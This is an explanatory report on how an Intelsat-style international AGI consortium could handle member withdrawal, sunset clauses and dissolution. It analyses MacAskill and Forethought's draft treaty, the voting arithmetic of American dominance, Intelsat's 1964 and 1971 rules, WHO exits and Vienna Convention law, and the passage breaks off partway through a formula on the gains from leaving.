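# Sunset and Exit Provisions for an International AGI Consortium

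## What is an international AGI consortium, and in what ways can one end?

An international AGI consortium is a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that several governments own, fund and oversee together. None exists as of December 2026, but there are proposals for one. An unusually detailed proposal is modeled on Intelsat, the consortium that the United States, a group of European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded in 1964 to own and run a global communications satellite system.

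Such a project would rest on a treaty. Its founders would have to decide whether to settle in advance what happens when a member wants to leave, or when the members want to close or sell the project. Exit provisions cover departures. A sunset provision ends an arrangement, or forces its members to renegotiate it, on a set date or when a specified event occurs. Intelsat's members faced these questions and turned their organization into a private company in 2001.

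AGI has no settled definition, and the two papers behind the Intelsat-based proposal define it slightly differently. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Rose Hadshar, defines AGI as one or more AI models that can match the best human performers at practically all economically important mental work. MacAskill's later research note for Forethought, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), gives a stricter definition, under which the system must be able to do essentially all economically useful tasks that people can do, more cheaply than the relevant humans at any level of expertise. A system that matched every expert but cost more to run than the experts earn would meet the 2025 definition but not the 2026 one. The difference matters for an exit treaty because MacAskill's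 draft ties its main deadline to the arrival of AGI and leaves an expert committee to decide, if necessary, when AGI has arrived.

A consortium that builds AGI differs from a treaty that limits AI development because it owns assets, so ending it raises questions of property as well as obligation. A treaty of that kind consists almost entirely of promises to refrain from something, such as training models above a certain size. When the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, it regained its freedom to build the missiles in question, and there was no joint property to divide. A consortium has data centres, chips, patents and, most importantly, model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model.

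Under MacAskill's proposal, members would both own the project jointly and agree not to train any model outside it with more than 10^27 FLOP (a count of the arithmetic operations used in training) unless the project approved and could check what they were doing. A government that left would presumably want its money back and the freedom to train large models again. The second demand would probably worry the other members more.

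### The proposal: "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill's plan has nine founding members: the five countries of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four that are important to the supply of advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). He leaves out Taiwan, despite its importance in chipmaking, to make China more likely to join. Other countries, and companies worth more than a trillion dollars, could buy in later. Members would contribute money, goods or services in return for equity, which would give them a share of the profits and, if they are governments, votes. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders 15% between them. Later members could buy another 23% in stages, and the last 10% would go to countries in good standing, which could include non-members that refrain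 from training their own frontier models. The consortium would contract AGI development to one or more companies (MacAskill's examples are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and own the resulting models.

MacAskill and Hadshar compare a joint AGI project to Intelsat, though CERN and the Manhattan Project come up more often in such discussions. They chose Intelsat because it was a commercial venture with strategic importance, and they think AGI will probably serve commercial purposes more than scientific or military ones. Intelsat was also set up quickly. The United States committed itself by law to a global satellite system in August 1962 and signed the founding agreements with its partners two years later. The first satellite was launched in April 1965, and by 1969 the system covered the globe. The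 2025 Forethought report does not recommend a joint AGI project. In the 2026 note, MacAskill tentatively favours one over a purely American project, regulated private enterprise or a UN-led effort, though he worries about bureaucracy and about how much power it would concentrate.

He expects most of the benefit to come from two features. The project would have a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in fact, which would let it slow down when development became dangerous. It would also make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship that controls AGI. Both features depend on members staying, because the monopoly lasts only as long as no capable member leaves to train its own models, and the partners can restrain the leading country only while it remains a member. Yet exit has received little attention.

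### How the satellite consortia worked

In Intelsat's permanent form, each country took part in two ways. The state was the Party, bound by the treaty, and it named a Signatory, often the national telephone company, to invest, pay and vote on business matters. The American Signatory was the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company that Congress had provided for in the 1962 act. COMSAT also managed the system for roughly Intelsat's first fifteen years.

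Each Signatory held an investment share, a percentage of the consortium's capital based on its use of the satellites. Heavy users put in more money, had more votes and received more of the returns. Under the first agreements, members also received free access to inventions and technical data, and the right to own and operate their own earth stations. They could expect contracts in proportion to their investment, but only where their firms were competitive on price and quality. COMSAT invited competing bids to build the satellites, and MacAskill proposes that his consortium similarly contract out the building of AGI.

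From 1973, under the permanent treaty, the states met in an Assembly of Parties, where each country had one vote. The Signatories met separately, and a Board of Governors, whose membership depended on investment shares, ran the business. This let foreign ministries deal with the treaty while telephone companies argued about tariffs and launch contracts. Anyone who wanted to wind up the organization therefore had to end both the commitments between states and the financial arrangements between investors.

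MacAskill's version is simpler. Governments would hold equity directly, with no Signatory in between, and every country with more than 1% of the investment would have a seat on the board. Companies could own shares but not vote. His version has no assembly in which a small country's vote would count as much as the United States' vote. Smaller members would probably need such an assembly to be heard on whether to close or sell the project, though it might seem a formality while the project is going well.

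Two other consortia followed the Intelsat pattern. Inmarsat, founded in 1979, provided satellite links to ships at sea, and its members privatized it in 1999. Eutelsat, founded provisionally in 1977, served Europe, and its members privatized it in 2001, the same year as Intelsat.

### Four kinds of ending

MacAskill and Hadshar say that they concentrate on Intelsat's early years and do not consider later developments in detail. This is reasonable for their purpose, since they wanted to know whether governments can found such a project quickly and on terms that the strongest of them will accept, and the evidence for that comes from the 1960s. But they explain the 2001 privatization only briefly, attributing it to competition and the end of the Cold War. They also do not include exit in their list of open questions for others to take up, which covers membership, voting shares, the sharing of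 benefits, enforcement and the spread of dangerous technology.

The 2026 draft treaty has no article on withdrawal or dissolution. It would be unfair to treat the omission as a policy choice, since MacAskill presents the text as work in progress, expects many of its details to be wrong, and does not plan to continue this line of research. A government that wanted to use the draft would have to write those articles from scratch and specify which kind of ending each one covers, because "the end of the consortium" can mean at least four things.

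In a withdrawal, one member leaves and the rest carry on. This takes the decision of only one government. MacAskill mainly considers treacherous departures. His plan gives the leaders of all founding members access to kill switches in the data centres and, if the technology allows, splits the encrypted model weights among the founders. Both measures are there in case the United States seizes the data centres once AGI exists. They do little to determine what a member is owed for its equity if it leaves with proper notice.

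An arrangement can expire without any member leaving. Intelsat's founders signed interim agreements in 1964 and promised to negotiate definitive ones, which took effect in 1973. The organization and its satellites carried on, but COMSAT lost the management of the system and the United States lost its guaranteed majority of the votes. An expiry can therefore shift a good deal of power without closing the organization. MacAskill's draft is likewise an interim arrangement, with definitive arrangements to follow within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. This is the draft's only sunset provision, and it has no fallback if the members cannot agree by the deadline.

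Dissolution goes further, ending the organization itself and dividing its assets and debts among its members. None of the three satellite consortia ended this way, so they offer no example of a full division of property. Such an example would have been a limited guide anyway, because members could each take a complete copy of a model but cannot each take the same satellite.

The members of Intelsat, Inmarsat and Eutelsat chose privatization: they transferred the business and its assets to a company with private shareholders. In each case a small treaty body, the residual organization, remained to ensure that the company kept performing certain public duties. The Forethought draft comes closer to providing for privatization than for any other way of closing down. It lets members decide, by supermajority, whether to pass the project's intellectual property, and the ability to commercialise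 it, to one or more private companies. Members could therefore transfer their most valuable asset under a treaty that places no duties on the buyer. The draft also has no procedure for a single member to leave.

One kind of ending can lead to another. Half of the consortium's computing power would be in the United States. If the United States withdrew and kept that half, the remaining members would still have a treaty and an organization, but they might have to end both soon afterwards.

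### What exists in late 2026

Governments have set up several new AI arrangements in 2026, some with names that could mislead. On 4 October the White House announced the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science, endorsed by the United States and 16 other countries. According to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026), the participants promised to widen researchers' access to "super intelligence" tools, data and computing, to try new ways of funding science, and to support young scientists. "Super intelligence" here most likely means AI in general, because a few days earlier President Trump had signed an order, described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The declaration is almost certainly not a plan to build something beyond human ability, and it contains no joint AGI project as IANS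 reports it.

Six of MacAskill's nine proposed founders (the United States, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Germany, Japan and South Korea) endorsed the Kyoto Vision, which shows that much of his group will agree to cooperate on AI when doing so requires little of them. The Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that in November the United States, India and eight other countries also agreed to cooperate on securing AI supply chains.

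The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in July 2025, looks more like a consortium from the outside, with a founding treaty, a council, a secretariat and a seat in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). Eight more, including Vietnam and Iran, signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify, Cao and Sun (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force.

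Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has gone through WAICO's agreement article by article. The organization is to match supply and demand for AI among its members, help them build capacity, align their standards and strategies, and promote global governance, all in the civilian domain. Its closest function to building AI is encouraging joint efforts towards an open-source ecosystem. Members pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union rather than buying equity. WAICO may earn revenue from cooperative projects, so its council could conceivably sponsor some joint technical work, but that would be very different from a consortium set up to build AGI.

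The wider field looks similar. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared 15 international AI bodies and instruments shortly before the Shanghai signing, from the European Union's AI Act to the BRICS countries' statement on AI governance. They found one camp that concentrates on rights and safety and often admits members by shared values, and another that puts sovereignty and development first. None of the 15 is a joint venture to build a model. This is only weak evidence that no such venture exists, because they chose their cases from governance arrangements and could easily have missed a shared laboratory. The comparison is better evidence that governments have so far mostly wanted rules, forums and access from one another on AI.

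Arrangements like these place few obligations on their members, and Indonesia and Kazakhstan have joined both the Chinese organization and the American-led science initiative. Leaving is also easy. The WAICO agreement allows a state to withdraw with at least a year's notice. The state would have to pay any contributions it owed, but it would have no investment share for the other members to value or buy back.

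## How much power can a dominant member hold, and what limits it?

A dominant member is one whose votes, territory, market or technology let it block or force decisions. Such a member may be able to rewrite a treaty's rules on leaving or closing the project, or refuse to apply them. The United States dominated Intelsat from the start, with about three fifths of the votes in 1964, and a second treaty limited it to two fifths from 1973. The AGI draft also begins with an American majority, and its supermajority rule restrains that majority less than it appears to.

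### Intelsat's voting rules in 1964

Under the first agreements, from 1964, an Interim Communications Satellite Committee governed Intelsat. Each Signatory had votes equal to its investment share, or quota, and needed a share of at least 1.5%, alone or combined with others, to have a seat. The negotiators based the shares on estimated telephone traffic. According to the 2025 Forethought report, they counted international calls and domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because it included calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

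The same report gives that share as 60.1%, but the treaty's annex gives 61.0%. The annex, printed in the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), lists nineteen Signatories, and their shares add up to 100% only if COMSAT, the American Signatory, has 61.0%. The 60.1% figure is probably a transposition of digits.

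This small error matters because it affects whether the United States could have lost its majority as new members joined. Every existing member's share shrank in proportion to make room for them, but the newcomers' original shares could not exceed 17% in total. The founders therefore kept at least 83% between them, and the United States kept at least 61 × 0.83, or 50.6%. Starting from 60.1%, it could have fallen to 49.9%. Forethought's figure for the American floor, 50.5%, is consistent with the annex but not with the 60.1% in the same report.

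A simple majority settled ordinary questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Fourteen matters needed wider support, including the type of satellite, the main budget categories, large contracts, launches, charges to users, the terms on which new countries joined, some decisions about withdrawal, and COMSAT's pay as manager. On these, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5 points. The United States initially held 61 points, so a proposal needed 73.5 to pass. The other Signatories had only 39 combined, so they could not pass anything on the list without the United States, and the United States needed 12.5 points from its partners.

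Canada, Australia and Japan held 8.5 points between them, so at least four more had to come from Europe. The European Signatories had 30.5 and could block a decision if nearly all of them voted together. If Britain, France or Germany had voted with the Americans and the three non-European allies, the block would have failed.

Even a united Europe could not block the most urgent decisions indefinitely. If the committee did not agree within sixty days on the satellites, budgets, contracts or launches needed for the first global system, the required margin fell from 12.5 points to 8.5, exactly what Canada, Australia and Japan could together supply. Forethought notes that the United States had insisted on bringing those three countries into the negotiations as a counterweight to the Europeans.

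These safeguards would have changed as Intelsat grew. Because the rule set only the number of outside votes and not whose they had to be, the United States could have obtained all 12.5 points from newcomers once they held their full 17%, without the support of any founding ally. The combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan would have shrunk to about 7.1 points, too little to give the United States even the lower margin.

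The quorum rule gave the dominant member, the American COMSAT, another kind of veto. A meeting was valid only if those present together had at least 8.5 points more than the largest member. The others could not reach that total without COMSAT, so it could stop business by staying away, but it could not hold a valid meeting alone.

Formal votes seem to have been uncommon. The committee had to seek unanimity first, and most of its decisions were unanimous. The voting rules still mattered, because everyone negotiating a compromise knew what would happen if the talks failed.

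### Why Washington promised to renegotiate

The 1964 agreement set a timetable for its own replacement. The committee had to recommend permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, the United States then had three months to convene a conference, and the members were to aim for a new treaty in force by 1 January 1970. The new treaty had to protect existing investments and give every member an opportunity to help determine general policy, but the 1964 agreement did not specify what the new voting shares would be.

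An American position paper for a meeting with the Europeans in Rome in February 1964 lists getting a system into operation quickly as the first American objective, followed by having it reflect American leadership. The paper is in *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, a State Department collection of official documents from 1964 to 1968. American officials judged that their bargaining power "may well be at its peak during the early years", while the United States had a monopoly of rockets and communications technology. They expected the Europeans to demand assurances about the final structure, possibly as a condition of letting COMSAT manage the interim one.

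The bargain made sense because the United States cared most about the early decisions. According to Forethought, it wanted a satellite design suited to global coverage, feared that new transatlantic cables would undercut the business, and wanted to prevent the telephone company AT&T from building a private system first. Everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink, so the United States was giving up influence that it would probably have lost anyway. Its negotiators still tried to make the interim period as long as possible. The American diplomat Tubby reported in *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State* that the US side had explained to Soviet officials why it would inevitably have the main influence in the early years.

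The Europeans had little technology to bargain with, but they gained leverage by negotiating together. COMSAT wanted to talk to governments one at a time. In March 1964 the Europeans' joint conference refused, writing that its members were "determined to negotiate in common". Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser, warned his superiors that bilateral talks might be impossible and that the company's insistence on them was irritating the Europeans. Within ten days of the refusal, he told the conference that an American delegation would arrive in early April. No European country had more than 8.4% of the eventual votes, and probably none of them could have secured the promise of a new treaty alone.

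### What the new treaty changed

The conference opened on schedule in February 1969, but the talks lasted 27 months. In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985), Washburn, who eventually led the American delegation, recalled that his predecessor Leonard Marks, its first leader, had expected to finish in a single meeting. He also said that Intelsat had 69 members when the talks began and 79 when they ended, and that the newer members wanted an international organization rather than one that the United States dominated. A compromise package from Japan and Australia broke the deadlock in 1970. The treaty opened for signature in August 1971 and took effect in February 1973, three years late.

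The delay favoured the United States, because the 1964 agreement set no end date for the American majority and remained in force until a replacement took effect. The United States could perhaps have kept its majority for longer by refusing every alternative, but it would have lost some goodwill and possibly some members.

The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971) changed the voting rules by capping each member of the Board of Governors at 40% of the votes, however much its Signatory had invested. The other Governors shared any excess votes equally. The cap did not limit investment or returns.

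If the Board failed to reach unanimity, it could pass a substantive decision in two ways. It needed the support of either four or more Governors holding at least two thirds of the votes, or all but three Governors, whatever their share of the votes. With 40% of the votes, the United States needed at least three other Governors holding a further 26.7% to pass a decision the first way. The other Governors could not reach two thirds without the United States, but they could overrule it the second way. On a board of twenty, this took any seventeen Governors. The United States therefore needed three allies to be sure of blocking a decision, whereas in 1964 it had needed none. The quorum rule had a similar alternative, so an American walkout could no longer stop a meeting.

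COMSAT also gradually lost management of the system. It kept the technical and operational work under a contract that ended six years after the treaty took effect, while a Secretary General took over other duties. A Director General answerable to the Board then took over all of the management. Washburn remembered a promise that the new management would contract out as much work as practicable to COMSAT. The treaty includes this promise but refers to "one or more competent entities" that could be of various nationalities, rather than naming COMSAT.

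Washburn said COMSAT gave ground because its managers saw that the change was inevitable as more countries built earth stations and joined. He was describing his own negotiation fourteen years later and may have been inclined to flatter everyone involved, but his explanation fits the circumstances. A global satellite system is of little use if other countries will not connect to it, and the international body that allocated radio frequencies gave each country one vote. The United States had gained its majority through its technology, but Intelsat's business depended on the consent of dozens of governments.

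The new treaty gave the United States more freedom over separate satellite systems than it had wanted. American negotiators were determined to have a single global system, while European governments wanted the right to build a regional one. The compromise allowed separate systems after a consultation about technical compatibility and economic harm to Intelsat, but the findings were only advisory. By 1985 the American telecommunications regulator had approved private competitors to Intelsat, and Washburn observed that the United States could go ahead even if the other members objected, because the treaty had no sanctions. The 40% cap limited American votes in Intelsat but left the United States in control of its own market, and an American law later forced Intelsat to privatize.

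### The arithmetic of the AGI draft

In MacAskill's draft, votes are proportional to equity, with 52% going to the United States, 15% to the other founders, 10% to countries in good standing and 23% to later buyers. Ordinary questions need a simple majority, so the United States could settle them alone. Major decisions need two thirds. In the Forethought draft treaty, these include the choice of AI company, limits on the values the developer may train into the models, deployment, the release of model weights, enforcement and amendments to the treaty.

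If every point of equity carries a vote and major decisions need two thirds, the United States can block any of them, because everyone else together has only 48 points. To pass one, it needs 14.7 points beyond its own 52. The eight other founders could supply these, but nearly all of them would have to agree, because they have only 15 points between them. The United States could also get the votes from later buyers and the recipients of the reserved shares. It could then pass a decision that every other founder opposed, much as it could eventually have outvoted Europe in Intelsat.

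This assumes that all equity carries votes, but companies' shares do not. The draft does not specify whether "two thirds" means two thirds of all equity or only of voting equity. If only voting equity counts, the United States' share of the vote grows as companies buy in. The table assumes that companies buy the entire 23% on sale.

| Equity that carries votes | Calculation | US share of votes | Extra votes the US needs for two thirds |
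|---|---|---:|---:|
| All of it | 52 ÷ 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 points |
| All except the 23% that companies buy | 52 ÷ 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Only the founders' 67% | 52 ÷ 67 | 77.6% | None |

The United States reaches exactly two thirds of the votes once 22 percentage points of equity carry no votes, so selling almost all of the available shares to companies would be enough. If the reserved 10% does not vote either, companies would need to buy only 12 points. The reserved shares may well carry no votes in practice, because only countries with more than 1% of the investment get a board seat, and a country that receives shares for its good standing has not necessarily invested anything.

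The problem would also exist on the day the treaty took effect. Before anyone else had bought in, the founders would hold all the issued voting shares and the United States would have 77.6% of them, unless the members decided to count unsold or reserved shares in the total. That is more than the two thirds needed to amend the treaty, so the United States could change it alone, including any clauses on withdrawal or closure, until other governments had bought more than 11 points. Intelsat's members were better protected even in 1964. An amendment to their business agreement needed approval from two thirds of the Signatories, with one vote each, and could not impose extra financial obligations on a Signatory without its consent.

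The main text of MacAskill's note also requires two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, to agree to major decisions, which he presents as a meaningful constraint on American power. The United States would have to persuade five allies, and any four could block it. The treaty text in the appendix omits this rule, probably by oversight, since he nowhere argues for dropping it. But a government negotiating from the appendix would have almost no protection beyond the equity percentages, which fail when companies are the main investors.

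The missing rule would also give the other members less power than Intelsat's headcount rule did. After 1973, nearly all the Intelsat Governors together could adopt a decision that the United States opposed. Under the missing rule, MacAskill's founders could only block a decision that the United States supported, because both versions of his plan leave the United States with an absolute veto.

The draft also omits two questions from its list of major decisions, which require a supermajority. One is whether the project should approve members' training of their own large models, which must be checked to ensure that they cannot meaningfully automate AI research. The other is whether the organization should change the training limit. Read literally, the draft would let the United States approve an American company's training run, or raise the limit for everyone, with its own 52% of the vote.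 If other members thought that an American project had broken the rules, the United States could block enforcement, which does require two thirds. MacAskill most likely did not intend this. Making both questions major decisions would help, provided that the treaty also included the founders' consent rule.

### Leverage outside the vote

A threat to leave can matter more than any voting rule. It is persuasive when the member making it could manage alone and the others could not. In 1964, when the Intelsat agreements were signed, the United States was much closer to that position than Europe. According to Forethought, European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realized that their technology was not good enough. COMSAT had already ordered Intelsat's first satellite before the signing, and the Americans could have launched without partners, though they had other reasons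 for wanting them.

A dominant member's withdrawal would also be expensive for the others. If a member withdrew from Intelsat under the 1964 rules, the committee had to increase the remaining members' shares to cover the gap. An American departure would have raised them by a factor of about 2.6, taking Britain from 8.4% of future costs to 21.5%. The AGI project would be more exposed. If the United States left before anyone outside the founding group had invested, the other eight members would have to pay roughly four and a half times as much to keep the same budget. They would also have to find somewhere to spend it, since half the computing power would be on American soil. The other governments could work out these consequences even if a US president never gave formal notice of withdrawal.

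The smaller members can also threaten to leave, but the threat is weaker because the next training run could go ahead without any one of them. They might have more leverage together, and MacAskill suggests that a few democracies form a coalition before approaching Washington, as the Europeans did in 1964. He imagines them threatening to build an "Airbus for AGI", after the European aircraft maker, or to buy up chips and use them only in an international project. Becoming able to do either would take years and a great deal of money, and the threat would be empty if AGI arrived first.

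Chip supply is probably the allies' strongest source of leverage over the United States. AI companies depend on chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, using machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can supply. The United States did not depend on any ally's technology in this way for its satellites. The Netherlands might hold about 2% of the equity in the AGI project, but its government could do more to slow a training programme than any other small shareholder. Taiwan would have similar power but, under MacAskill's plan, no founding seat.

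This leverage is temporary because cutting off supplies affects only the chips that a country has yet to receive. It loses force once the United States has a domestic industry or enough chips to finish developing AGI. A cutoff would also hurt the supplier's own companies. MacAskill acknowledges that governments are far from considering such threats today, but he expects them to behave differently if they believe AGI is close. Nobody has tested this kind of threat between allies on this scale, so any estimate of its strength is a guess.

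The treaty could also remove the allies' leverage. One inducement the Forethought note proposes for Washington is a commitment by the allies to supply a certain number of chips, and perhaps to sell the most advanced ones only to the project. An ally that made this promise unconditionally would give up its strongest means of pressure by joining. Making continued supply depend on respect for the voting rules would be safer, but a dispute over whether someone had broken them would then put the whole project at risk.

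A dominant member can also gain power by controlling the company that does the work. COMSAT cast the American vote in Intelsat and managed the system, and the US president appointed three of its fifteen directors. The other members reduced the resulting conflict of interest by requiring the committee's approval for contracts above $500,000 and for COMSAT's pay. This problem would be harder for an AGI consortium, because the company would have unusually close knowledge of the models and would have to obey the law where it operates. MacAskill's examples of possible contractors are all American or American-owned.

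In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The dispute began when the company sought assurances that the government would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

A government willing to do this to a domestic supplier could put similar pressure on a consortium's contractor without a consortium vote. Other members would have no obvious standing to object. The kill switches and split encryption keys MacAskill proposes are meant to guard against seizure of the system, not pressure on its developer. Using contractors in several countries would help somewhat, if enough of them could do the work.

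### The price of American participation

MacAskill defends the American majority mainly because it is feasible. The United States leads in AI, and without an international project it will probably dominate AGI anyway, through its companies or a national programme. Giving it one vote among nine would be fairer, but would leave the country little reason to join. On this view, the allies should compare a 15% share of a project they can influence with no share. A majority also allows quick decisions, which may matter if the technology is moving fast and hesitation is dangerous.

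The early history of Intelsat supports this argument. European governments accepted a guaranteed American veto for the interim period because the alternative was a system in which they had no say. They gained access to the technology and a promise that the terms would change, and the terms did change within a decade.

The second half of that history may not repeat itself. In 1964 both sides expected Europe to catch up, so it was reasonable for Europe to wait and for the United States to trade away later influence for little in return. But if the first capable AI systems speed up further AI research, the leading country may be stronger after five years than it was at the start, and have less need of its allies and their chips. The 2025 Forethought report acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to give up later influence if its dominance is growing. Yet the 2026 draft schedules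 the renegotiation for up to five years after AGI arrives, when the allies may have the least to offer.

The American lead might not grow, since rivals could copy the important methods, and the United States might still want foreign markets, electricity and political support. But its allies would take a large risk by relying on either possibility. Intelsat's interim agreement of 1964 let the American majority continue until the members agreed on a replacement, and the other members got a new treaty because the United States still had reasons to want their participation. An AGI consortium that copied this arrangement could remain under interim rules indefinitely.

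The allies probably have the most leverage before they sign, while the United States still wants their chips and money. They could use it to get the founders' consent rule into the treaty text and to make the two-thirds threshold count all equity, including non-voting equity. A cap on American votes from the first day would protect them better, but it would also make the United States more likely to refuse to join. MacAskill's judgment that the United States would refuse anything much less than a majority is plausible, but no government has yet asked it.

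## When may a member leave, and what does it still owe?

The Forethought draft has no article on withdrawal, so a government that wanted to leave the AGI consortium would have to rely on general treaty law. Most of that law is in the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. The United States has never ratified the Convention, but lawyers widely regard its rules on withdrawal as customary law, which binds even states that haven't ratified the Convention.

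Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to leave a treaty in whatever way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 allows a state to leave only if the parties intended to permit withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and the state must give at least twelve months' notice. Article 62 also allows a state to leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically alters what they still have to do. A state cannot rely on a change that it caused by breaking the treaty.

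Article 62 would rarely help a member of an AGI consortium. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that it might apply if a country outside an AI treaty gained a realistic chance of building better systems than the members, but the treaty he discusses caps the size of training runs and involves no joint project. MacAskill's draft already provides for the arrival of AGI and for uncooperative outsiders, so a member could hardly claim that either was unforeseen.

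Article 56 leaves more room for argument. A departing government could point out that the draft is only an interim arrangement and copies Intelsat, whose treaties allowed withdrawal. The others could reply that a monopoly on training large models is pointless if members may leave. The first argument is probably a little stronger, but a government would be unwise to invest billions of dollars relying on it. The lack of a withdrawal clause also favours the dominant member, the United States, which at the start could amend the treaty alone and so add an exit clause whenever it wanted. The Netherlands would need everyone's consent to leave, or would have to win the argument under Article 56.

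### The World Health Organization's missing exit

In March 2025, Argentina gave notice that it was leaving the World Health Organization (WHO), which has no exit clause. Its government relied on articles 54 and 56, according to Think Global Health's *Argentina, the WHO, and an Exit Door That Doesn't Exist*. When seven Soviet-bloc states tried to leave in 1949 and 1950, the WHO classed them as "inactive" without accepting that they had gone. In May 2026, the member states considered competing texts on Argentina's withdrawal, including one that would have recognized it. They settled on a compromise that only "noted" Argentina's letter, as BSS's *WHO members note Argentina's withdrawal letter* (2026) reports.

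When the United States joined the World Health Organization (WHO) in 1948, it reserved the right to leave if it gave a year's notice and paid its dues in full for the fiscal year. The US Department of Health and Human Services dates the formal exit to 22 January 2026. By May, Washington still owed about $260 million for 2024 and 2025, and diplomats broadly preferred to keep its status vague, according to Daily Sabah's *WHO members meet as hantavirus, Ebola outbreaks raise alarm*.

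A health agency can tolerate members whose status nobody will define much more easily than an AGI consortium could, because a government's status in the consortium would determine whether it could lawfully start training large models. The unpaid dues are also a warning to anyone drafting an exit clause, since the United States left without meeting the clear financial condition attached to its right to leave.

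### Intelsat's three-month exit

Intelsat's permanent treaty was much clearer. *Article XVI*, reprinted by Japan's space agency (JAXA), allowed any Party or Signatory to leave by written notice, without giving a reason. The withdrawal took effect three months after the notice arrived or, if the member preferred, when Intelsat next recalculated investment shares.

A member leaving Intelsat lost its seat and votes in all Intelsat bodies on the day its notice arrived, so it could not vote on budgets that others would pay. It also took on no new liabilities from that day. It still had to contribute its share of the capital for contracts that Intelsat had "specifically authorized" before the notice, and for liabilities arising from earlier acts or omissions. The Board of Governors could waive some or all of these obligations.

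If a Party left, its Signatory left with it. If only the Signatory left, the government had to become the Signatory itself, name a new one, or leave too. A government could replace its Signatory at any time, provided the new one took over all the old one's outstanding obligations. A country could therefore reorganize its telephone industry without giving up membership.

The Assembly of Parties could also expel a state that had broken the treaty by deeming it to have withdrawn. This required two thirds of the Parties present and voting, with one vote each, so the United States could not veto its own expulsion. It would be able to in MacAskill's consortium, where votes are allocated by equity.

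The rules on money were stricter. A Signatory that was three months late with a capital payment lost its rights automatically, and after another three months the Board could recommend its expulsion. A suspended Signatory still had to pay, so the other members could leave it suspended for as long as they liked, which was often worse for the defaulter than expulsion.

Article 21 of the Operating Agreement, the business agreement among the Signatories, covered the final settlement. Within three months of a departure, the Board had to send the former Signatory a statement. The Board calculated what Intelsat owed by multiplying the Signatory's investment share by Intelsat's current valuation. The statement also listed any overdue sums and the Signatory's share of the earlier commitments, with a payment schedule. Intelsat then repaid the value of the share over roughly the period in which it was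 repaying the other Signatories' capital, unless the Board chose to pay faster, and the Board set the interest rate. Intelsat repaid the later contributions in the same way, so the money a former member paid in after leaving was more like a compulsory loan than a penalty.

An expelled Signatory received the same settlement as one that had left in good standing. This did little harm in a satellite business, where a breach might be an unpaid bill. In an AGI consortium, the other members could have to pay a large sum to a government they had just expelled for training a forbidden model.

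Intelsat was quicker to pay members that had never accepted the permanent treaty. It had to buy them out in dollars, or a currency convertible into dollars, within ninety days after they accepted the Board's figure, unless both sides agreed to a longer period. The better terms seem fair, since these members had not chosen to leave but had seen their old agreement expire and disliked its replacement. An AGI consortium that moves from interim to definitive arrangements may well need a similar clause.

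The Republic of China, the government in Taiwan, left INTELSAT in 1976 under Article XVI, the withdrawal article. According to the United Nations' copy of the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, its notice was dated 10 September and took effect on 10 December. The People's Republic of China joined the following August. Taiwan most likely left because of the contest over which government represented China, which Beijing had largely won in the United Nations system by then. Article XVI did not require a member to leave merely because its status in the International Telecommunication Union had changed, so Taiwan could choose its own date.

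The episode is good evidence that the timetable worked, but it did not test the kind of exit that should worry an AGI consortium, in which a member times its departure to follow a technical success. Taiwan was leaving for diplomatic reasons, had no rival satellite network to build, and had nothing to gain from such timing.

### Leaving after a breakthrough

Suppose an AGI consortium adopted Intelsat's rules unchanged, and a member with a 5% share gave notice after the board had authorized $40 billion of contracts. The member would owe up to $2 billion, less anything it had already paid towards those contracts, and would get the money back over time. It would owe nothing for contracts the board authorized after the notice. If the next training programme cost $400 billion, the remaining members would have to cover the departing member's $20 billion share.

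The board could protect itself by authorizing several years of work at once, since members who leave remain liable for whatever it has already approved. But committing to years of training runs would make it expensive to slow down if development became dangerous.

Intelsat's rule suited satellites because a member that left also gave up a network it could not easily replace. In AI research, finding a method that works may cost far more than repeating it. Under the same rule, a member could help pay for the research, learn the method, give notice, and be free of the training limit three months later. Intelsat's rules also let a departing Signatory keep its other rights, including the right to request technical information, until the three months were up. In an AGI treaty, this would let a member keep collecting research results after announcing that it was leaving to compete.

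In purely financial terms, a member gains by leaving when

W + R − F > s × (P − C).

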